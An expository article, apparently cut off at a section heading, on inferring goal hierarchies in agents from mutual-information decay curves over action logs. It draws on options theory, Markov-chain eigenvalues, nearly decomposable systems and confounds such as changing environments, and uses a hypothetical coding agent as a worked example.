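# Nested timescales of subgoals and top-level goals in hierarchical agents

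## Hierarchical agents and information that fades with time

A hierarchical agent is a person, animal or machine that pursues a long-lasting goal through shorter ones. Someone cooking dinner for guests, for example, shops for an hour and then chops vegetables. Each subgoal shapes behaviour only until it is done, while the goal of serving dinner shapes it until the guests have eaten. In a record of such behaviour, actions a few steps apart should depend on each other strongly, because they usually serve the same subgoal, and actions far apart should still depend on each other a little, because they serve the same top-level goal. Researchers in both neuroscience and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward) work with this picture. It is much less settled whether finding two separate timescales in a record justifies concluding that the agent has a hierarchy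 of goals.

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer. A user might ask one to fix a program that prints yesterday's date on invoices. The agent might then search the files for the word "date", open two of them, change a line, run the tests, see one fail, change another line and run the tests again. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a paper on training such agents, describes much the same order as typical (locate, read, edit, test, revise) and adds that agents may repeat or interleave the steps. How much could an observer work out about what the agent is trying to do from the list of actions alone, without the user's request or the model's written reasoning?

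An agent's recent actions probably give an observer quite a lot of information about its next few steps and less about the whole job. A burst of searching suggests that the agent wants to find the fault. Finding it is a subgoal, a short-lived aim that a stretch of behaviour serves. The top-level goal is the longer-lasting aim that governs which subgoals the agent takes up, which here is to fix the date. An agent told to make the invoice code run faster would also search, read, edit and test, so most single actions fit either job. An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions, given what it has seen. A trajectory is the time-ordered record of its observations and actions in one run.

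Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, studied 120 trajectories from three coding agents, with 2,822 steps in total, or about 24 per run. They sorted the actions into eight kinds, including exploring files, searching, writing a fix and running tests, and counted recurring sequences of four actions. Successful runs balanced exploration, fixing and testing, while failing runs tended to repeat actions without making progress. They also labelled by hand how each step related to its neighbour, but left out relations between distant steps because these are hard to label systematically. Four actions may be enough to cover a subgoal, but they are far too few to cover the goal of the run. Measuring statistical dependence avoids the need to interpret each step, since it requires only the kinds of action and their order.

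### Options

The usual formal model of subgoals comes from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999). It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent sees the state of its environment at each step and picks an action, and the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on that state and action. An MDP has no way to represent a course of action that lasts several steps, so Sutton and colleagues add options. An option consists of an initiation set (the states in which the agent may start it), an internal policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a termination condition, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state. For opening a door, the initiation set contains the states with a door in them, the policy covers reaching for the knob and turning it, and the option ends once the door is open. The agent uses a separate policy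 over options to choose a new option whenever the last one ends.

That definition doesn't require an option to have a goal. "Search until the function turns up" is an option that serves a goal, but a routine with a stopping rule and no goal would also be an option. Sutton and colleagues introduce subgoals only later in the paper, as a way to improve options the agent already has.

The termination condition determines how long an option lasts. In the simplest case, an option ends with probability 0.1 after every step, whatever the state. Let D be its average length in steps. The agent always takes one step, and with probability 0.9 the option continues, with an expected D steps remaining, so D = 1 + 0.9D and D = 10. Lengths vary widely around this average. About 35% of such options run for more than 10 steps and 12% for more than 20, while nearly a fifth end within two. A constant probability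 keeps the arithmetic easy, but most real options end for a reason, such as the door being open or the search having succeeded.

The sequence of options an agent chooses is a semi-Markov process. The time between choices varies, but where an option ends, how long it takes and what reward it brings depend only on the option and the state in which it began. Sutton and colleagues prove this for any MDP with any fixed set of options. At the level of individual actions, the hierarchy shows up in a trajectory as an extra dependence on the past. Picking up an object and putting it down can call for different actions in the same intermediate state, so an observer who knows the state still cannot predict the action without knowing which option is running. Earlier actions help with the prediction because they are evidence about the option.

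A standard example is a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. Each room has two options, one for reaching each of its hallways, and the goal is either in a hallway or in the middle of a room. Moving the goal changes which hallway the agent heads for but not the route to each hallway. Someone watching the agent cross a room can soon tell which hallway it is heading for, but can say much less about where it will finally stop.

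Later designs set the timescales more explicitly. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and Saenko, 2018), the goal stays constant for a whole episode while the agent's upper level gives the lower level a series of subgoals, each with a step limit that the program's user chooses. In the paper's smallest example, the agent must get from square 1 to square 5 of a row. The upper level sets square 3 as the subgoal and then square 5, and the lower level needs two moves to reach each.

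Zheng, Yue and Lucey (2017), in *Generating Long-term Trajectories Using Deep Hierarchical Networks*, assume that professional basketball has "multiple well-separated timescales", with movements that take milliseconds and aims, such as getting past two defenders towards the basket, that last several seconds. They had no record of the players' aims, so they treated the next spot where a player came to rest as his goal and used it in the first stages of training a network to imitate him. Professional sports analysts found the imitations more realistic than those of networks without goals. This is decent evidence that the assumption helps with imitation, but not that the players' own aims have those timescales.

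*Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* (Mazzucato, 2022) describes mouse behavior similarly, with sniffs and limb movements lasting less than a second, exploratory sequences several seconds, and foraging minutes or longer.

### Measuring how fast the past stops mattering

Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. For two variables X and Y it is

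I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

with the sum running over all pairs of values. It is zero when X and Y are independent, and it is one bit when each is a fair coin toss and either settles the other. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, prefer it to the correlation coefficient for sequences of symbols, because a correlation requires multiplying values together and averaging them, and nobody can multiply "search" by "run tests".

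A decay curve plots the mutual information between an action and a later action against the lag, which is the number of steps between them. The lag starts at one step and increases one step at a time. Correlation can replace mutual information when the actions are numeric or take only two values.

Suppose the coding agent has two modes, searching and editing, and switches from one to the other with probability 0.1 at each step. The sequence of modes is then a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. If the agent is searching now, the probability that it is searching is 90% one step later, 66% five steps later, and 55% ten steps later, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. The difference between the probabilities of the two modes is multiplied by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 at each step, and the correlation between modes τ steps apart is 0.8^τ.

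The decay time is the lag over which an exponentially fading dependence falls to about 37% (1/e) of its value. For this correlation it is 4.5 steps. Mutual information fades twice as fast, with a decay time of 2.2 steps. Lin and Tegmark prove that in a Markov chain that can get from any state to any other and does not run in a fixed cycle, mutual information at a long lag τ shrinks as λ₂^(2τ), where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities, here 0.8. (They call log 1/|λ₂| a decay timescale, but it is a rate and must be inverted to give a number of steps.) The modes themselves last ten steps on average, so a decay time does not directly give the length of a subgoal.

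A related measure is mixing time, the number of steps a chain needs, from any starting state, for its state probabilities to come close to their long-run values. "Close" usually means that no probability is off by more than a quarter, and the two-mode agent reaches that point in four steps.

Nikolov's *Random Walks and Markov Chains* gives two examples of chains that never lose all information about their starting state. The first has two sets of states with no transitions between them, so the current state always identifies the starting set. A coding agent whose top-level goal stays the same throughout a run is similar. A run about dates never turns into a run about speed, so the decay curve can level off above zero. The second chain alternates between two groups of states on even and odd steps. An agent that strictly alternated between editing and testing would do the same, and its curve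 would stay above zero even without a long-lasting goal.

A single decay time also applies only if information fades exponentially. Lin and Tegmark measured this fading in English and French text, a Bach partita and part of the human genome, and found curves closer to power laws. A power law has no single decay time because its proportional rate of decline keeps slowing.

### Dependence between actions, and information about a goal

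In the two-mode example, the observer could see the modes. Real logs record actions rather than modes, and an agent in the middle of editing will sometimes run a search. If the action matches the mode 80% of the time, the mutual information in bits is as follows.

| Lag in steps | Mode and later mode | Mode and later action | Action and later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.173 | 0.061 |
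| 5 | 0.079 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.0030 | 0.0011 |

The figures drop from left to right because noise can only remove information. Lin and Tegmark state this ordering for any process with hidden states. Further down the table, the figures in all three columns soon shrink at the same rate. How steeply the curve falls therefore depends on the hidden process, and its height depends on how noisily the actions express that process.

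An observer can estimate how strongly actions depend on earlier actions from the log alone, but needs runs whose goals are known to measure how much the actions reveal about a hidden goal. Either quantity can be high while the other is near zero. For example, an agent that picks one of two text editors at random when it starts, and then sticks with it, produces strong dependence at every lag that has nothing to do with its goal. Another agent might go through the same forty routine steps under either of two goals, and open the payroll file under only one of them. That one step reveals the goal, yet the actions hardly depend on one another. If distant actions do share information, the ordering in the table guarantees that some hidden state carries at least as much, but not that this state is a goal.

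### Information at a distance

Information that survives at long lags may also help explain which abstract concepts people use. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, conjectured that most of these concepts summarize the information about a thing that matters far away from it, and that many kinds of mind would settle on roughly the same ones. His argument in *The Telephone Theorem* is based on the whispering game. As a message passes from player to player, its mutual information with the original can only fall or stay level. Since it cannot go below zero, it approaches a limit, and near that limit each player must pass on nearly all the information that is left. The later steps of a long chain therefore conserve almost perfectly whatever survives. In a box of gas, collisions scramble the positions of the molecules but conserve energy and the number of molecules,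 which physicists use to describe a gas. Time can take the place of distance. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a hidden variable a natural latent if two parts of the data are independent given its value and either part alone is enough to determine it. One of their examples is a Markov chain in which, over some number of steps, one component of the state almost certainly stays the same and the rest gets scrambled. The lasting component is then approximately a natural latent between the start and the end. A persistent goal would qualify on the same terms, because an observer could infer it from an early or a late stretch of the run and, once the observer knew it, the early stretch would be no further help in predicting the late one.

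The requirement that either part be enough might be met by splitting a long coding run into two halves, even though no single search reveals the goal. Wentworth and Lorell do this with a loaded die, comparing the first 500 rolls with the next 500 because no single roll reveals the bias. Independence is harder to get, because an edit in the first half changes a file that then affects the second half whatever the goal is. The surviving information also need not be compact. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, a critical review, points out that the theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary and applies even to chains that lose no information. One reader of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* suspected that agents would need a separate explanation, because long-range information in a gas comes from averaging over many similar parts, whereas in an agent many different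 factors may combine to produce a result.

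## What theory predicts for an agent with two levels of goals

The coding agent that only switched between searching and editing contained one process, so its decay curve had one decay time. A goal that governs the agent's choices adds a second process. Suppose a coding agent works on a large program for weeks, and its top-level goal is always either to repair faults or to make the program faster. The goal flips with probability 0.001 per step, so each goal lasts 1,000 steps on average. The agent has two options for pursuing either goal. It can debug, by following a wrong value back through the code, or profile, by measuring which parts of the program take longest. After every step, the running option ends with probability 0.1, and the agent then picks again, possibly choosing the same option. It picks debugging with probability 0.8 if the goal is repair and 0.2 if the goal is speed. An observer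 sees which option is running at each step, but not the goal.

### Deriving the decay curve

Debugging counts as +1 and profiling as −1, and repair counts as +1 and speed as −1. The two goals are equally common in the long run, as are the two options, so both averages are zero. The correlation between the values at two moments is therefore the average of their product.

The goal is easier to analyze because its changes don't depend on the options. As with the two modes in the earlier example, its correlation shrinks by a fixed factor at each step. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) gives this factor as the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, minus one. Here that is 0.999 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.998, so the goal's correlation at lag τ is 0.998^τ.

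For the options there are two cases. With probability 0.9^τ no option ends during the τ steps, the same one is still running, and the product is 1. Otherwise the agent has made at least one new choice, and the later option can resemble the earlier one only because the same goal influenced both. The average value of a fresh choice is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 under repair and −0.6 under speed. If the goal is the same at both moments, the average product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the chance that the goal has flipped in between multiplies this by 0.998^τ. Together,

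C(τ) ≈ 0.9^τ + (1 − 0.9^τ) × 0.36 × 0.998^τ ≈ 0.64 × 0.9^τ + 0.36 × 0.998^τ.

The last step approximates 0.998^τ as 1 where it multiplies 0.9^τ. The error is small because 0.9^τ is nearly zero before 0.998^τ falls far below 1. A full calculation, which uses the goal at the exact steps when the agent made its choices, changes each weight by about 0.0001.

The mutual information follows directly, since there are only two options and they are equally common. The options at two moments match with probability p = (1 + C)/2, and

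I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

| Lag in steps | Fast part | Slow part | Correlation | Chance that the options match | Mutual information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.359 | 0.935 | 97% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.223 | 0.353 | 0.576 | 79% | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.326 | 0.329 | 66% | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.132 | 57% | 0.013 |

Mutual information falls by two-thirds from lag 1 to lag 10, and by five-sixths from lag 50 to lag 500. On a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis, where exponential decay is a straight line, the curve starts steep and then bends into a much shallower line. The fast part of the correlation has a decay time of 9.5 steps, and the slow part has a decay time of 500 steps. The two parts are equal at about lag 6, and by lag 28 the fast part is a tenth of the slow one, so the bend falls roughly between those lags. Its position depends on the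 weights of the two parts as well as their decay times, so it does not directly give the length of an option.

If the goal never changed during a run, the slow part would stay at 0.36, and a curve pooled over many runs, half of them with each goal, would level off at about 0.096 bits. But within any single run, the agent would pick debugging at a constant rate, and an observer who measured correlation around that run's own averages would find only the fast part. Short runs have nearly the same problem even when the goal can flip. The coding runs that Bouzenia and Pradel studied averaged about 24 steps. The agent described here would keep one goal throughout 98% of runs that short, so almost all the evidence of its goal would lie in the differences between runs.

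### How strongly the goal shows

The slow part has a weight of 0.36 because the two goals differ by 0.6 in how often the agent picks debugging, and this difference is squared because the goal has to act on two separate choices to make them alike. If the agent picked debugging 60% of the time under repair and 40% under speed, the weight would be only 0.04. Mutual information would fall even more, by a factor of about 80 in the tail, because at long lags it is proportional to the square of the correlation. At lag 50 it would be about 0.001 bits instead of 0.08. A goal that influences every choice an agent makes can therefore be very hard to detect in a decay curve.

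*Fraudulent White Noise* (Riechers and Crutchfield, 2019) derives the correlation for any process driven by a finite set of hidden states, and finds that the outputs affect it only through their average in each state. Suppose an agent has three options, numbered −1, 0 and 1. Under one goal it always picks 0, and under the other it picks −1 or 1 with equal probability. The average is zero under both goals, so the correlation does not detect the goal at all, even though the agent never uses the same option under both. Mutual information does detect it, because it is calculated from the options themselves rather than their numbers.

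Mutual information also fails to detect some goals. Suppose one goal makes the agent search, edit and test in a repeating cycle, and the other reverses the cycle. Each option takes up a third of the steps under either goal. Whichever option is running now, all three are equally likely a few dozen steps later, because the agent's place in the cycle has become unpredictable. The slow part therefore has a weight of exactly zero, even though the goal lasts 1,000 steps.

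Recording switches instead of options solves the problem in this case. A switch from searching to editing happens under only one of the two goals, so a single switch is enough to identify the goal, and the directions of two switches 50 steps apart share about 0.72 bits. Looking at slightly longer sequences may not be enough in other cases. Riechers and Crutchfield show how to build processes whose structure is missing from all pairs, triples and larger combinations up to any chosen size. A decay curve that falls quickly to zero therefore doesn't rule out a long-lasting goal.

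### Eigenvalues as timescales

The same approach works for any number of goals and options, as long as the combination of goal and option forms a Markov chain. The coding agent has four such combinations, and a transition table gives the probability of each one coming next, given the current one. Applying the table τ times gives the probabilities τ steps later. *The difference between memory and prediction in linear recurrent networks* (2017) gives a short proof that the correlation after τ steps is a weighted sum of terms λ^τ, where each λ is an eigenvalue of the table. The proof rewrites the table in terms of separate patterns, each of which the table multiplies by its eigenvalue λ, so τ applications multiply it by λ^τ. It assumes that the table can be rewritten in this way, which is usually so. An eigenvalue between 0 and 1 has a decay time of −1/ln λ steps, which is 9.5 steps for λ =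 0.9 and 500 for λ = 0.998.

*Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) uses this to interpret models of animal behaviour. It interprets each pattern as an adjustment in which the animal does some things more often and others less, and the eigenvalue determines how long the adjustment lasts. One of its toy examples is an animal that is asleep, awake, or awake and alert. The animal moves quickly between the two waking states and slowly in and out of sleep. The fast pattern shifts probability between the waking states, and the slow one shifts it between sleeping and being alert.

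They also derive an approximation that explains Lin and Tegmark's finding that mutual information fades twice as fast as correlation. They write each probability as its long-run value plus a small deviation and expand the logarithm in the definition of mutual information. Because the deviations sum to zero, the first-order terms cancel, leaving the squared terms as the largest. For the two options of the coding agent, the result is I ≈ C²/(2 ln 2) bits. This is almost exactly right at lag 500, where it gives 0.0126 bits. At lag 1 the deviations are no longer small, and it gives 0.63 bits when the true figure is 0.79.

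Squaring a sum of two exponentials produces three, which here have decay times of 4.7, 9.3 and 250 steps. The 9.3-step term comes from the product of the fast and slow parts and does not correspond to a separate process in the agent. Fitting decay times to the unsquared correlation avoids this spurious timescale.

Vastola and Rajan then ask how a hierarchy affects the eigenvalues. If a slow chain and a fast chain are independent, each eigenvalue of the combined chain is the product of one eigenvalue from each. (They work in continuous time, where the corresponding rates add.) In a hierarchy, the slow chain's current state sets the fast chain's transition probabilities. If the slow chain changes rarely enough, the fast chain behaves between changes as if the slow state were permanent, and settles down long before the next change. The combined chain therefore has roughly the eigenvalues that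 the fast chain has under each slow state, plus a few slow eigenvalues from the changes between slow states.

For example, an agent with three goals and ten options has 30 combinations of the two, and so 30 eigenvalues. Each goal contributes nine fast eigenvalues, changes of goal contribute two slow ones, and the last is the eigenvalue of 1 that every chain has. In principle, an observer could count the goals by adding one to the number of slow eigenvalues. A model that other researchers fitted to mouse behaviour shows the predicted pattern.

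The argument rests on singular perturbation theory, the mathematics of systems with a very fast part and a very slow part. *Reduction of Markov chains with two-time-scale state transitions* (2013) describes the usual version for Markov chains, in which the table of transition rates combines strong and weak interactions and a single parameter controls the balance between them. The results are exact only in the limit where the fast part is infinitely faster than the slow part.

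For the coding agent, the theory predicts two fast eigenvalues of 0.9, one for each goal, and a slow one of 0.998. These are close to the exact values of 0.9, 0.898 and 0.998. But an agent whose goal had no influence on its options would have the same eigenvalues, since 0.9 × 0.998 = 0.898. In this example, we can therefore identify the two timescales from the eigenvalues, but not whether one process governs the other. We could learn more from them if the goal changed how long options last. If options ended with probability 0.1 under repair and 0.02 under speed, the fast eigenvalues would be about 0.90 and 0.98. Two independent processes with two states each could not produce both of these along with the slow eigenvalue.

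### Nearly decomposable systems

Ando and Simon (1961) developed this way of separating a system for economics, in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, long before it was applied to behaviour. A common illustration is a well-insulated building with several rooms, each divided by thin partitions into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the differences within each room disappear in a few hours, while the differences between rooms take days to disappear. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict later temperatures.

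Ando and Simon call a system nearly decomposable if its variables fall into groups with strong links inside each group and very weak links between groups. They show that such a system behaves like a set of independent subsystems, one for each group, in the short run, and like an aggregate system with a single variable for each group in the long run. The coding agent's transition table is nearly decomposable.

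| From | To repair, debug | To repair, profile | To speed, debug | To speed, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, debug | 0.97902 | 0.01998 | 0.00092 | 0.00008 |
| Repair, profile | 0.07992 | 0.91908 | 0.00002 | 0.00098 |
| Speed, debug | 0.00098 | 0.00002 | 0.91908 | 0.07992 |
| Speed, profile | 0.00008 | 0.00092 | 0.01998 | 0.97902 |

The large entries form two blocks, one for each goal, and the probabilities of leaving a block add up to 0.001 in each row. Repair work and speed work are like the rooms, and the options are like the cubicles. When predicting fifty steps ahead, an observer who knows the present goal gains almost nothing from also knowing which option is running.

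The approximation's accuracy depends on how strongly the groups are linked. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, expresses it in terms of the maximum coupling between groups and two properties of the groups themselves. For the coding agent, the error is small. The approximation treats each goal as permanent and predicts that the agent spends 80% of its repair work debugging. The true figure is slightly lower, at 79.5%, because an option sometimes continues after the goal it was chosen under has ended.

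### Testing whether one process governs the other

Timescales are nested if the current state of the slow process sets the statistics of the fast one. Since the eigenvalues can be the same with or without nesting, a test for nesting has to use the slow variable itself. If the goal governs the options, the record of options should show long-range dependence that disappears once the observer accounts for the goal, while the short-range dependence should remain. The mutual information between the coding agent's options, in bits, is as follows.

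| Lag in steps | Goal unknown | Goal known and unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.076 |
| 50 | 0.080 | 0.00002 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0 |

This works because of a property that Riechers and Crutchfield describe for all processes with hidden states. Once an observer knows the hidden state at one step, earlier outputs don't help predict the next output. The coding agent's full state consists of its goal and its running option. Fixing only the goal removes all dependence between outputs except what comes from an option continuing to run.

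The test has to start from long-range dependence in the fast process's own record, because an unrelated slow variable can add long-range dependence to a joint record. Suppose that the agent changes its text editor with probability 0.001 per step and chooses its options by coin toss, so the editor has no influence on the options. A log that lists both at each step will still have a bend in its decay curve, and holding the editor fixed will remove the long-range dependence, just as holding the goal fixed did. In the log of options alone, options 50 steps apart share only 0.00002 bits even when the editor is not held fixed, so there is no long-range dependence to explain.

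Two decay times can also arise without any slow variable to hold fixed. *What do we mean by the dimensionality of behavior?* (Bialek, 2020) gives an example in which a visible and a hidden variable have the same time constant and influence each other equally, so neither governs the other. The visible variable still has two decay times, because the difference between the two variables changes slowly. If the coupling strength is 0.9 on a scale where 1 is the limit, the longer decay time is 19 times the shorter. The paper also draws a weaker conclusion that does apply to the coding agent. If behaviour has only two visible states and its correlation does not fade as a single exponential, some hidden state must carry memory. The conditioning test can then check whether a particular goal supplies that memory.

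The order in which goals and options change offers further evidence. Vastola and Rajan point out that a combined chain can look different when run backwards, even if the slow and fast chains each look the same in both directions. For example, the coding agent is debugging 79% of the time at the moment its goal switches from repair to speed, but only 21% of the time when the goal switches from speed to repair. Its options change after the goal does, whereas in a record played backwards they would change first. An observer needs to know the goals to see this because, as Bialek notes, the correlation between two-valued states is the same in both directions.

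The hard part of the test is knowing the goals. Suppose an observer labels the goal of each run and is right for 90% of them, with errors equally likely for both goals. Fixing the label then removes only 64% of the slow part, reducing its weight from 0.36 to 0.13. Any long-range dependence that remains could come from something other than the goal, or just from wrong labels.

### Narrow gaps and fixed durations

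The coding agent's goals last 100 times as long as its options. In the next table, the options still last 10 steps on average, with a decay time of 9.5 steps, but the goals are shorter.

| Average length of a goal in steps | Decay time of the goal's part in steps | Weight of the goal's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 49 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 24 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 12 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 9.5 | no separate part |

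Little changes as the average goal length falls to about 100 steps. With goals of 25 steps, the two decay times are so close that an observer could distinguish them in few records. The weight is also misleading by then, because its square root would put the goal's effect on the agent's choices at 0.98, when it is still 0.6. With goals of 20 steps, the two eigenvalues are identical and the correlation becomes (1 + 0.019τ) × 0.9^τ, which has no bend. The curve shows only one decay time, even though the goal lasts twice as long as an option and governs every choice. This happens because a flip replaces a goal with its opposite, so the goal's correlation fades in about half the goal's average length, whereas when an option ends, the agent chooses again and may pick the same option.

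Vastola and Rajan exclude tables they cannot break down into separate patterns, as in the 20-step case, and they warn that pooling the fast eigenvalues may be inaccurate when the gap is too small. With 25-step goals, their rule gives two fast eigenvalues of 0.9, but the second is actually 0.83. The conditioning test is more reliable because, if the observer knows the goal at every step, the remaining dependence between options still fades as 0.9^τ, however short the goals are.

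Fixed durations violate a different assumption of the eigenvalue account, that an option is equally likely to end at every step. *Hidden semi-Markov models with inhomogeneous state dwell-time distributions* (2024) explains that a process with arbitrary durations is generally not a Markov chain in its visible states, but becomes one if the durations follow the geometric distribution that a constant ending probability produces. Suppose the coding agent's options all last exactly 10 steps. The fast part of the correlation is then roughly 0.64 × (1 − τ/10), which falls in a straight line to zero at lag 10 and stays there, so it has no decay time. The slow part is almost unchanged, though, and the bend becomes a sharp corner at lag 10, which makes the length of an option easier to read.

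The main difficulty arises when the order is also fixed, as it was for the agent that strictly alternated between editing and testing. An agent that repeatedly searches for 10 steps, edits for 10 and tests for 10 has a 30-step cycle. As *A Tutorial on the Spectral Theory of Markov Chains* (2022) explains, a chain with a strict cycle has as many eigenvalues of size 1 as the cycle has steps, and the patterns associated with them never fade. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) shows that the correlation in such cases approaches a repeating sequence instead of a constant. The mutual information between this agent's options would swing between about 0.58 and 1.58 bits forever.

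Treating each step of an option as a separate state turns the process back into a Markov chain, but the states no longer correspond to options. A 10-step option, for example, becomes ten successive states. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) warns that the standard criteria are likely to favour models with too many states when researchers wrongly assume that state durations are geometric. It cites beaked whales, whose foraging time at the bottom of a deep dive is far from geometric. Someone who counted an agent's subgoals this way could easily find too many.

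Another solution is to measure the lag in switches between behaviours instead of in time. *Measuring the repertoire of age-related behavioral changes in Drosophila melanogaster* (Overman, Choi and colleagues, 2022) does this for fruit flies, to separate how long a fly spends on each behaviour from the order in which it does them. This would be a mistake for the original coding agent, which has only two options and so alternates between debugging and profiling whatever its goal. The goal affects only the durations. An unbroken stretch of debugging, including any repeats, lasts 50 steps on average under repair and 12.5 under speed.

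## Why a decay curve alone does not identify a goal hierarchy

An agent that picks short options to serve a long-lasting goal usually produces a decay curve with two timescales. An observer can't safely infer a goal hierarchy from such a curve, because changing surroundings, gradual drift, unrelated processes and lasting differences between agents can all produce the same curve. A deeper hierarchy may also produce a curve with no separate timescales.

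### Hierarchies with many levels

Most plans have more than two levels. Fixing the invoice date, for example, involves finding the fault, which involves reproducing the error, which involves running the program on a suitable date. In *Critical Behavior in Physics and Probabilistic Formal Languages* (2017), Lin and Tegmark derived the decay curve for sequences with this kind of structure. They start with a single symbol, replace it with q new ones, replace each of those with q more, and so on. The probabilities for each new symbol depend only on the symbol it replaces, not on that symbol's neighbours, which makes this a simple probabilistic context-free grammar. If the symbols represent a plan, the first is the top-level goal, the last row is the actions, and the symbols in between are subgoals.

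Neighbouring actions often come from the same immediate subgoal. For two actions τ steps apart, the nearest common ancestor is typically about log_q τ generations back, so the path between them through the tree has about 2 log_q τ links. Mutual information fades exponentially along this path, for the same reason as in a Markov chain. But the path grows only as the logarithm of the lag, so

I(τ) ∝ q^(−γ × 2 log_q τ) = τ^(−2γ),

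where γ is larger when symbols resemble their parents less. Exponential decay along the tree becomes a power law along the sequence.

For example, suppose that every subgoal splits into two and that each is one of two equally common kinds, with a 90% chance of being the same kind as its parent. The correlation between a subgoal and its parent is then 0.8. Doubling the lag adds one parent-child link on each side of the path, so it always multiplies the correlation by 0.64, whether the lag goes from 5 to 10 or from 500 to 1,000. In the earlier agent with two modes, doubling the lag from 5 to 10 multiplies the correlation by 0.33, and doubling it again multiplies it by 0.11. The tree's curve has no decay time and no bend, however many levels of goals the agent has.

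This result requires a balanced tree, and many plans are lopsided. Someone working through a to-do list does the next item and then "the rest", which splits the same way. Two items τ places apart on the list are about τ links apart in the tree, so mutual information, which decays exponentially with distance in the tree, also decays exponentially along the list. Lin and Tegmark's theorems cover this case because a grammar that grows only at one end is equivalent to a Markov chain with hidden states, which cannot produce a power law. A deep hierarchy can therefore produce either a power law or exponential decay, depending on its shape.

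Several research groups have nevertheless treated power-law decay as evidence of hierarchy in child speech, birdsong and the actions of chimpanzees. Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, tested this argument on sentences, which linguists generally agree are hierarchical. A parse tree divides a sentence into phrases, and the phrases into smaller phrases and words. They asked whether mutual information fades exponentially with the number of links between two points in the tree, whether distance in the sentence grows exponentially with that number, and whether parse trees have the statistics of a context-free grammar. They mainly used about a million parsed sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*.

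The answer to all three questions was no. Along the tree, a power law fitted the mutual information much better than an exponential did. Distance in words grew roughly as the number of links to the power 0.72, because English sentences branch mostly to the right, much like the to-do list. In a context-free grammar, once the categories of two phrases are known, the contents of one give no information about the contents of the other. In the real sentences, they still gave information, even when the phrases were far apart. The results were the same for Wikipedia articles and for Japanese text, which branches to the left. The word classes along each sentence still showed power-law decay. Sentences therefore have both a hierarchy and power-law decay, but Lin and Tegmark's argument does not explain the decay by the hierarchy.

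Nakaishi and colleagues also fitted a context-free grammar to the newspaper sentences and used it to generate about 13 million trees. Mutual information in such trees must eventually decay exponentially with the number of links, but here it followed a power law because the trees were too small to reach the range where the proof applies. The researchers doubt that the argument applies to child speech, birdsong or chimpanzee actions, since those sequences are about as short. The same doubt applies to the coding runs that Bouzenia and Pradel studied, since a run of 24 steps has room for fewer than five rounds of splitting in two.

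They leave open whether the argument works for whole texts, where chapters, sections and paragraphs form a larger hierarchy, because existing collections that mark this structure are too small to test it. They also suggest looking for the origin of the power law in critical phenomena, the long-range correlations that physical systems show near a phase transition. Some of the long-range information in whole texts may have a simpler source. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Critical Behavior from Deep Dynamics*, remark that most of it seemed to come from web-style markup in their Wikipedia sample and from poems in their French one.

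### An environment that changes like a goal

Even the clean two-level curve has other explanations. Suppose the coding agent has no top-level goal and handles whichever user report is next in the queue, debugging if the report is about a crash and profiling if it is about slowness. Periods in which 80% of reports are about crashes alternate with periods in which 80% are about slowness. The periods switch with probability 0.001 per step, as the goal did before, and each option still ends with probability 0.1.

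This agent has the same transition table as the agent with a goal, except that "repair" is renamed "crash period" and "speed" is renamed "slow period". Every sequence of options therefore has the same probability under both accounts. The decay curves are identical, and so is every other statistic calculated from the options, however long the record.

The conditioning test can solve this problem only if the observer can see both the goal and the environment. Holding the kind of period fixed removes the long-range dependence, just as holding the goal fixed did. If an agent's manager sets its goal based on the queue, the goal and the kind of period may always change together, in which case holding either one fixed gives the same result.

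Nicoletti and Busiello (2021), in *Mutual information disentangles interactions from changing environments*, analyze a physical version of this problem. Random noise jostles two particles that do not influence each other. The noise is equally strong for both particles, and its strength jumps between two levels. If the jumps are rare, a large movement by one particle suggests that the noise is strong and that the other particle is probably moving a lot too. An observer who cannot see the noise level therefore finds mutual information between the particles, which can reach one bit if the two levels are equally common and very different in strength. If the jumps are very frequent, each particle responds only to the average noise and this mutual information disappears. Mutual information that persists when the jumps are very frequent must therefore come from a real interaction. *Mutual information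 in changing environments* (2022) extends this approach to larger systems and non-linear interactions.

The reasoning about the particles also applies to the coding agent, although the particles are compared at the same moment and the agent's options at different times. If crash and slow periods alternated at random at each step, options 50 steps apart would share 0.00002 bits of information instead of 0.08. If a goal were the cause of the 0.08 bits, shuffling the queue would not change that figure.

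### Independent processes and drift

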